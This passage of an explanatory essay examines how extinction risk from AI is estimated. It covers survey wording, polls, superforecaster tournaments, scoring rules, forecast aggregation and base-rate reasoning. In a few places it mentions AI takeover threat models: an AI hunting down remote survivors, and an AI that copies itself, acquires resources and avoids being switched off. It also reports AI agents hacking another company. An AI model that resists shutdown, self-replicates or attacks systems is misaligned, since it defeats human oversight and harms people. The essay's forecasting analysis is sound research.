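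When FRI removed the rarest events from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained, which supports the suspicion about the list. Karger thinks these people may have no feel for small probabilities, or may be choosing the lowest number, whatever it is, to say that the risk is very low. If the second explanation is right, the 1 in 30 million figure depends partly on FRI's choice of examples, much as the 2% figure depends partly on the percentage scale.

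Comparisons with known events can still improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. As Karger says, one success isn't much evidence. Rodriguez could also reason from lightning to stings because both kill people every year. Nobody knows whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than death by lightning, so the comparison helps a respondent much less.

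The experiment gives reason to distrust both public medians but no way to choose between them. Specialists' answers may also depend on the percentage scale, but FRI hadn't tested how much when Karger gave the interview. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on experts because most of them had already formed a view. That is plausible, but another reader pointed out that an effect much smaller than the public's could still be enormous. Even a thousand-fold reduction would turn an expert's 3% into 0.003%.

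### Careless answers

Some respondents don't read the question, and others answer as a joke. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a LessWrong post about a survey of 300 Americans, also recruited through Prolific, reports that some participants didn't take all the questions seriously and that some answers contradicted each other. Such answers distort the result most when the true figure is small, because they can overstate it by far more than they can understate it.

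Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about extinction. Of these, 960 think about it and write 1%, while 40 click on 100% just to finish the survey. The mean is (960 × 1% + 40 × 100%) ÷ 1,000, or 4.96%, and the median is 1%. The careless 4% have multiplied the mean by almost five. If the other 960 had all written one in a million, the mean would still be about 4%, almost entirely because of the 40 who weren't paying attention.

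The median gives good protection here. Deleting every answer of 100% would be a mistake, because a few people sincerely think extinction is certain. It is better to look for contradictions, such as a respondent who gives a higher chance of extinction by 2050 than by 2100. The median does not protect against a poor scale, because that affects everyone's answers, and the figures that fell sharply in FRI's experiment were medians.

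Careless answers have less effect on polls that count people in broad categories. If a tenth of a sample picked at random from five answers, they would add two percentage points to each. Those two points would be a small part of Quinnipiac's 73%, but they could be most of a 3% result.

### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has several of these problems. The event, on 11 March 2026, was about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill all humans. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study.

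About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. They answered AI Impacts' general question with the added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which probably raised the answers. Respondents chose from seven labelled ranges, from "very unlikely or impossible" (under 5%) to "near certain" (above 95%).

Before the talk, the median answer was the middle range, 40–60%, which the survey described as "roughly a coin flip". Some people may have chosen it because they didn't know, since only 17% said they were very or completely confident in their estimate. The lowest range was "under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was one in a million had to choose that, and the analysis counted their answer as 2.5%.

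Self-selection probably explains more of the high starting point. Before the event, 93% of the 89 agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 and 70% of US voters in a national poll in July 2023. Opinion may have shifted since then, but the audience was far from typical even of its own university.

After the event, the median answer moved up one range, to 60–80%. Using the midpoint of each range, the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and six moved down. Newcomers moved most. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher answer and none a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up.

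An hour of argument can evidently change the minds of people new to the subject, at least briefly. The study had no comparison group that heard a different speaker, and nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. Some people may also have felt pressure to give a higher answer after the talk, although the survey was anonymous. The percentages are of little use as estimates of the risk, but the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that first opinions change easily.

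### What polls measure well

Polls are much better at measuring how many people are worried than how large they think a risk is. They can also compare different worries on the same scale. Earlier polling that Rethink Priorities summarised on the EA Forum found the public substantially less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or climate change. This comparison is valid even if "concerned" can't be translated into a percentage, as long as respondents use the word in roughly the same way for each threat.

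Pollsters can also track how opinion changes over time if they repeat the same question. In September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% said the opposite. Those figures had changed little since March, even though AI agents had hacked into another company over the summer, so people's general attitude to AI seems to change less than the news about it. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll and the two thirds in Politico's can't show a trend, because the questions differ.

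Support for policies also depends on wording, but much less than estimates of extinction risk do. When Rethink Priorities asked about a pause in AI research, 51% of Americans were in favour and 25% against. The polling firm YouGov had used several other wordings and found between 58% and 61% in favour. The highest level of support is about a fifth above the lowest, whereas the medians in FRI's experiment differed by a factor of more than half a million.

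The options a poll offers still affect the result. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow down, while only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Apparently, some people who would choose a pause over continuing would also accept a slowdown. The CBS News poll also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

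The largest majority was for regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. People can support such standards whether they put the risk of extinction at 50% or 0.1%, or worry only about fraud.

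## What trained forecasters estimate

Superforecasters have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars, usually no more than two years ahead. In a large tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Surveys that ask AI researchers or the public for a percentage usually produce much higher figures. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figure seriously, but they earned it on questions whose answers soon became known, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way.

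### Scoring a forecast of extinction

Forecasting tournaments usually grade people with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Under this rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

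For very unlikely events, though, the score hardly separates a good forecast from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 0.4% chance in the coming year and another gives it 3%. If humanity survives the year, they score 0.000016 and 0.0009, a difference of less than 0.001. On an ordinary question about an event that doesn't happen, a forecast of 50% beats one of 51% by 0.0101, more than eleven times as much, so one such question could outweigh ten years of these extinction forecasts.

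Waiting longer doesn't help. If the true risk were 3% every year, a forecaster who said 3% would score slightly worse than a forecaster who gave a lower number in every year that humanity survived. Her score would overtake his only in the year humanity was destroyed.

Betting fails for a similar reason. Suppose a contract pays $100 if humanity is extinct by 2100. A trader who puts the chance at 20% should in principle pay up to $20 for it, but she could never collect the winnings, so she would sensibly pay nothing. The market price would stay near zero whatever traders believed. The blog Astral Codex Ten asks whether superforecasters gave lower estimates in 2022 because they could receive no money or recognition after extinction. It concludes that this was probably not a major factor, partly because most of the prize money was for other things.

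### Predicting the other forecasters

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, and his co-authors proposed a partial solution in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They wanted tournaments to measure how well people predict both events and each other's judgements. Their main tool was reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had already described and tested in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021).

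The organisers recruit forecasters with good track records and divide them into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows. The organisers can pay out as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about the year 2100.

Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why this might produce honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number all three settle on, anyone who switches loses the prize, so the prize alone doesn't favour the careful answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work,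 and they expect such work to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

The argument depends on careful people reaching the same answer. A forecaster who has studied AI for years and believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 1%, will win more by writing 1%. The proposal's remedy for facts that some forecasters might miss is to make the groups large. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups don't solve the problem when the other group has heard a forecaster's judgement and rejected it.

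In a randomised experiment, forecasters who tried to predict each other's forecasts were as accurate as those working under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the experiment had to use questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts of extinction.

### The tournament of 2022

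FRI used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and had 59 questions. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first made their forecasts privately, then worked in online teams, with superforecasters and experts on separate teams. Later the two groups debated each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the task, and treats their forecasts as the best available for biological catastrophes, though not necessarily correct.

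Participants also wrote explanations of their forecasts, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive ones. On each long-range question, they gave their own forecast and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so participants could state an unusual view without losing money, but they had no direct financial reason to make their own forecasts accurate.

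The institute published these medians for AI on the EA Forum. It defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

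The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their figure for 2030 is 200 times as high. The two groups differ less about how likely a catastrophe is to lead to extinction. Dividing the extinction figure for 2100 by the catastrophe figure gives about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, but these ratios suggest that most of the disagreement is about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people.

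Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause human extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%). Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because a nuclear war would probably leave people alive in bunkers and on remote islands, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

Forecasters who gave low figures doubted that an AI would bother to kill everyone. They argued that this would be a huge logistical task, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Those who gave high figures mentioned engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and said that an AI might need to succeed only once. Some also thought it might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of its work, for example by lowering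 the temperature, in which case living somewhere remote would not protect people.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would embarrass them by checking their forecasts for 2100. They also note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first pattern is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks that only much more advanced AI is dangerous would also expect most of the risk to come later, but the overestimate is harder to explain without bias.

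The format may also have discouraged people from changing their minds. Commenting on FRI's announcement of the results, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous participants. Another wanted video calls instead of comment threads. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. He also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he met.

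Who took part matters as much as how they debated. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% did, against 19% of the superforecasters). The experts' 3% estimate comes from a small group that may have been unusually open to arguments about extinction, while the superforecasters' 0.38% comes from people who mostly specialised in other fields.

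Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than AI experts, mainly because they were better at predicting each other. Both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply know each other's opinions. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting the future, these medians suggest that the risk is lower than either group's overall median, though the top fifth of AI experts was just five people.

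### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

FRI tested whether a longer and more focused debate would work better. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, who thought the risk from AI was very low, and 11 worried experts, who thought it was high. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups debated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

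The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group went from 25% to 20%, though many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

The two groups agreed more than these figures suggest. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant saw an 88% chance. The sceptics put the chance that AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

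The worried group's median estimate of when AI will replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps.

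The participants put much of their work into finding "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance.

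The rules of probability limit how much the sceptics can expect to learn from this, because today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their chances. If a sceptic's estimate is 0.1% today and there is a 1% chance that the finding will raise it to 1%, then her estimate without the finding, x, must satisfy 0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x, so x is about 0.091%. Hearing in 2030 that no AI has these abilities would therefore barely change her estimate, while the opposite finding would raise it tenfold, but still only to 1%.

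A year-long war between major powers would also matter to the worried group, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. They otherwise cared most about progress in alignment. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. Resolving one of the best cruxes would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points on average. Most of their disagreement is about the decades after 2030.

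### The 2026 panel

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes in *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the survey's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked about the chance of a catastrophe that AI directly causes. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios.

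| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine these into a single figure, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely, and ignores everything in between, gets 6% by 2100. None of these figures is an estimate of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the extinction figures were about a fifth to a quarter of the catastrophe figures. If the same proportion held here, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be roughly 0.4% to 0.5% with slow progress and 2% to 2.5% with rapid progress.

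Slowing AI down wouldn't necessarily cut the risk from 10% to 2%, because the difference between two conditional forecasts isn't always an effect of the condition. Karger's earlier paper on reciprocal scoring gives the example of mask mandates, which a forecaster might link with more deaths simply because governments impose them when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, a panellist who hears that progress was rapid might infer that companies were reckless or regulators weak, and deliberately slowing progress might not remove those other dangers. Many panellists would probably still agree that slowing AI down would reduce the risk somewhat, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that rapid progress leaves society and governments less time to adapt.

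Panellists disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the threshold of 10% of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

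The institute also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in other threats that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right.

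Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. Most forecasters were thinking of cyberattacks or of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A superforecaster can evidently expect serious accidents from AI and still think extinction very unlikely.

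The experts of 2026 don't look more worried than those of 2022, despite four years of rapid progress in AI. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if rapid progress continues, slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that condition. But the two groups are made up of different people, and the earlier one drew heavily on the effective altruism community, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried.

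FRI revised its first LEAP report because of an error in how it had presented a question that asked panellists to predict others' judgements. Readers can easily mistake answers to such a question for predictions about the world. A panellist who expects 20% of her colleagues to say in 2030 that progress has been rapid doesn't necessarily give rapid progress a 20% chance. She may be certain that progress will be moderate and expect a fifth of her colleagues to misjudge it.

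### A record of underestimating AI

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had known outcomes (most of the 59 questions asked about several dates). The superforecasters had done badly on AI. They had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports a similar pattern on three tests of language models.

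| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts were closer than the superforecasters on all four results, but the results aren't independent, because one surprise about how fast language models improve would affect all of them. If they were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts would have given the actual outcome a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did. The experts' real advantage is much smaller.

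The experts were further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' forecast was again higher. The experts had expected more change in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were clearly more accurate than members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change.

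Whether the superforecasters' error about AI's abilities should make us distrust their extinction estimate depends on how they reached it. The estimate rests partly on a judgement about when powerful AI will arrive. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered another question, which assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. (The first figure differs from 0.38% because not everyone took part in the later survey.) Someone who believes the superforecasters greatly underestimated the pace of AI could reasonably multiply their estimate by four or five.

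The error may also come from assuming that tomorrow will resemble today, a habit that affects more than estimates of timing. The assumption works well on most questions, as the success of the "no change" rule shows, but it fails when something changes abruptly, as happens in nearly all the scenarios in which AI kills everyone. Someone who missed the olympiad result because she distrusted predictions of rapid progress may be underestimating the risk of extinction for the same reason.

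An AI's ability to solve olympiad problems is weak evidence about whether it would try to kill people or could reach them all. Even assuming AGI, the superforecasters put the risk at only 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. The sceptics in the 2023 project already thought it 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at most mental work this century, yet their final estimate of the risk was 0.12%. When FRI contacted a few of the tournament's forecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most kept their estimates.

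The tournament's data also give little reason to move towards either side. Participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-run risk than less accurate participants. If the same fault led people to underestimate both AI progress and the risk of extinction, accuracy might have correlated with risk estimates. However, only four of the resolved questions concerned these AI milestones, and accuracy on other topics, such as hydrogen prices, has little to do with long-run risk.

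The olympiad result is a good reason to discount the superforecasters' near-term forecasts. Their figure of one in a million for extinction by 2030 rested heavily on the assumption that AI would still be weak by then. For 2100, the record supports raising their estimate several-fold, to around 1% or 2%. Raising it to 20% would also require rejecting their view that an advanced AI would probably not exterminate humanity.

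Some people with good arguments of their own have given the superforecasters only a little weight. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% before reading the results, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% afterwards. He was inclined to defer to people with good records, but less so after hearing their arguments, which he found poor. A commenter on FRI's announcement also noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an especially strong record, gives higher estimates of the risk from AI than the average superforecaster does.

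### Combining forecasts that differ a thousandfold

Individual answers within each group vary very widely around the medians in this section. In the tournament's published data, the superforecasters' answers on extinction by AI by 2100 differ by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI experts' answers range from one in a thousand to near certainty. Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all its questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

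In the tournament, the top of the confidence interval for the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from all causes is only about twice the bottom. The interval shows how much the median might change if FRI recruited another group of similar people. It can be narrow even when individuals disagree wildly, and it doesn't measure how close the median is to the true risk.

The method for combining such answers is partly a matter of choice. For example, five forecasts of 0.1%, 0.5%, 3%, 20% and 90% have a median of 3% but a mean of 22.7%, and the 90% forecast contributes 18 percentage points of that mean.

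A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The five forecasts correspond to odds of about 0.001, 0.005, 0.031, 0.25 and 9. Their product is roughly 0.00000035, and the fifth root of that is 0.051, which converts to a probability of 0.051 ÷ 1.051, or about 4.9%. This method gives a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 about the same weight as a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

Extreme answers affect the three methods differently.

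| Change to the five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 22.7% | 4.9% |
| The highest rises from 90% to 99% | 3% | 24.5% | 7.6% |
| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 3% | 22.7% | 1.3% |

Changing one forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million barely changes the mean but greatly lowers the geometric mean. A single forecaster who writes zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four believe. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when people find small probabilities hard to express. Nobody has tested how far the superforecasters' answers would fall on the "1 in X" scale, which sharply lowered the public's.

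When forecasters' estimates are closer together, the method of combining them matters less. Samotsvety (2024) combined four estimates of the chance of a third world war: 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. The group took the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves and got 15%. The ordinary mean would have been 18% and the median 11%.

FRI prefers medians, and on the resolved questions the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancelled out. On extinction, though, the five forecasters in the example may hold incompatible theories of what a superintelligence would do, and the truth needn't lie in the middle. The mean of 22.7% is the sensible figure to act on if one of the five theories is right and we can't tell which. If the forecasters are instead making noisy guesses from the same evidence, the median or the geometric mean is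 better, which puts the estimate between 3% and 5%.

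## Estimating from past cases when the event has never happened

Humanity has never died out, and no superintelligent rival has ever attacked it. Statisticians have methods for estimating the chance of events that have never happened, and these methods give useful limits on the chance of some dangers. But they need past occasions on which the event could have happened, and there are none for a superintelligent rival. Anyone who estimates from the past has to pick substitute cases, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

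### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 600 people and none has a serious reaction. The drug may still be dangerous to a small share of patients. If the chance of a reaction is p, the chance that n patients all escape one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at 3/600, or 1 in 200, after 600 cases without a reaction. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30. It warns that a count of zero doesn't show that a drug is harmless, and says reviewers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm.

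The rule of three gives an upper limit. For a best guess, people often use a formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the formula estimates its chance in the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no reactions in 600 patients, the estimate is 1/602, or about 0.17%, a third of the upper limit.

Laplace's rule assumes that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After hundreds of trials this assumption hardly matters, but with no trials it determines the whole answer. Humanity has never confronted a superintelligence, so n is zero, and the formula gives a 50% chance of destruction in the first confrontation. The rule of three gives no upper limit. Counting years instead of confrontations doesn't help much. Three full years have passed since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and after three years without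 extinction, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next year at 1 in 5. That figure is high because the record is short, not because of any evidence about AI.

### 200,000 years of survival

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has identified. They assumed a constant yearly rate of extinction μ, so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and calculated which rates would have made humanity's survival so far very unlikely.

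| Record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, from an older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If the natural risk of human extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, we would expect about 14 extinction events in 200,000 years, and humanity's chance of surviving the whole period would be about e⁻¹⁴, or one in a million. The true natural risk is therefore almost certainly lower. The rule of three, with each year as a trial, gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000 a year.

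Other evidence fits these limits. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 when corrected for gaps in the fossil record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates for mammals of up to 1.8 extinctions per million species each year. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years.

The strictest limit on the risk of natural extinction, 1 in 870,000 a year, comes to about 0.009% for the period from 2022 to 2100. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by AI over the same period at 0.38%, more than forty times as high. The superforecasters thus considered AI far more dangerous than nature, even though they gave lower estimates than the AI experts.

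The 200,000-year record doesn't contradict them, because the limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk, and no superintelligence existed in that time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to illustrate how fast a new danger can exceed the old limits. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. By those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest limit on the natural risk.

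Modern conditions can also make old dangers worse. For example, air travel could spread a natural disease that would once have died out locally. But anyone who claims that natural disease now poses a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the danger at least 14-fold, or 870-fold under the strictest limit. The risk researcher Seth Baum, cited in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), points out that the strictest limit ignores how these old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

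### Only survivors can look back

Anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it hasn't, however dangerous the past was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy all observers.

A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows how this could happen, using the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that the human line survives one. Suppose that on each of 100,000 worlds there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and a 1% chance of surviving it. Catastrophe strikes 10,000 worlds, and life that leads to observers continues on 100 of them. It also continues on the 90,000 worlds that escaped, so only 0.11% of the 90,100 worlds with observers have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 0.11% as the risk would underestimate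 it about ninety-fold.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of a low risk. The ninety-fold error arises after a single period of danger. If the danger recurs, only about 3 in 100,000 such worlds would still be inhabited after 100 periods. People with a long history therefore have good reason to think that their world was never so dangerous. According to Thomas, this evidence cancels the distortion, so the frequency of catastrophes in a long record is a fair guide to the true rate.

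He compares the opposing view to a fishing story. A woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so she can't learn from her catch how many small fish are in the pond. But the holes in her net normally have nothing to do with the fish, whereas we are here only because there has been no fatal catastrophe. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the six-inch holes would be evidence that the pond had no small fish.

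Some researchers would still object that in a large enough universe a few lucky planets will have observers whatever the risk, so our being on one proves little. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits by counting only histories in which a species survives long enough to do science. When they assumed that science arises at a random time, their limits rose by less than a factor of two. In a very deadly world, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, observers would look back on about 1,000 years of their species' past, rather than the 200,000 that we do.

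The limits on natural risk fail only if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop and could not have arisen much earlier. That is hard to believe, because people in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The limits therefore seem sound. The dispute matters little for a superintelligent rival, since there is no long record for survivorship to distort.

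### Choosing the past cases

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and they call the frequency of the event within that set the base rate. They have several candidate reference classes for a superintelligent rival.

The most alarming precedent is the fate of other kinds of human. Within the last 100,000 years *Homo sapiens* shared the Earth with Neanderthals, Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, and all three are now extinct. With three extinctions in three cases, Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance of extinction in the next such case. This is the nearest thing on record to a contest between intelligent species, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some hominins to extinction. But three cases are very few, and archaeologists still argue about how much climate and small populations contributed. The replacement was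 also slow, and it was incomplete because Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, leaving some of their DNA in most people outside Africa.

The gap in ability between Neanderthals and modern humans was also small. A superintelligence would have a much larger advantage over people, so this difference is not reassuring. A more hopeful difference is that Neanderthals and modern humans needed the same game and shelter, while a machine would need energy and materials and might compete with people less directly, at least at first.

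Animals provide far more cases. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* evaluated 29,400 vertebrate species and found that about 543 of them, or 1.8%, have disappeared since 1900. At the background rate of the last two million years, about six would have died out in a century. Human dominance has thus made extinction far more common, though most weaker species have survived so far. The study counted another 515 species on the brink of extinction.

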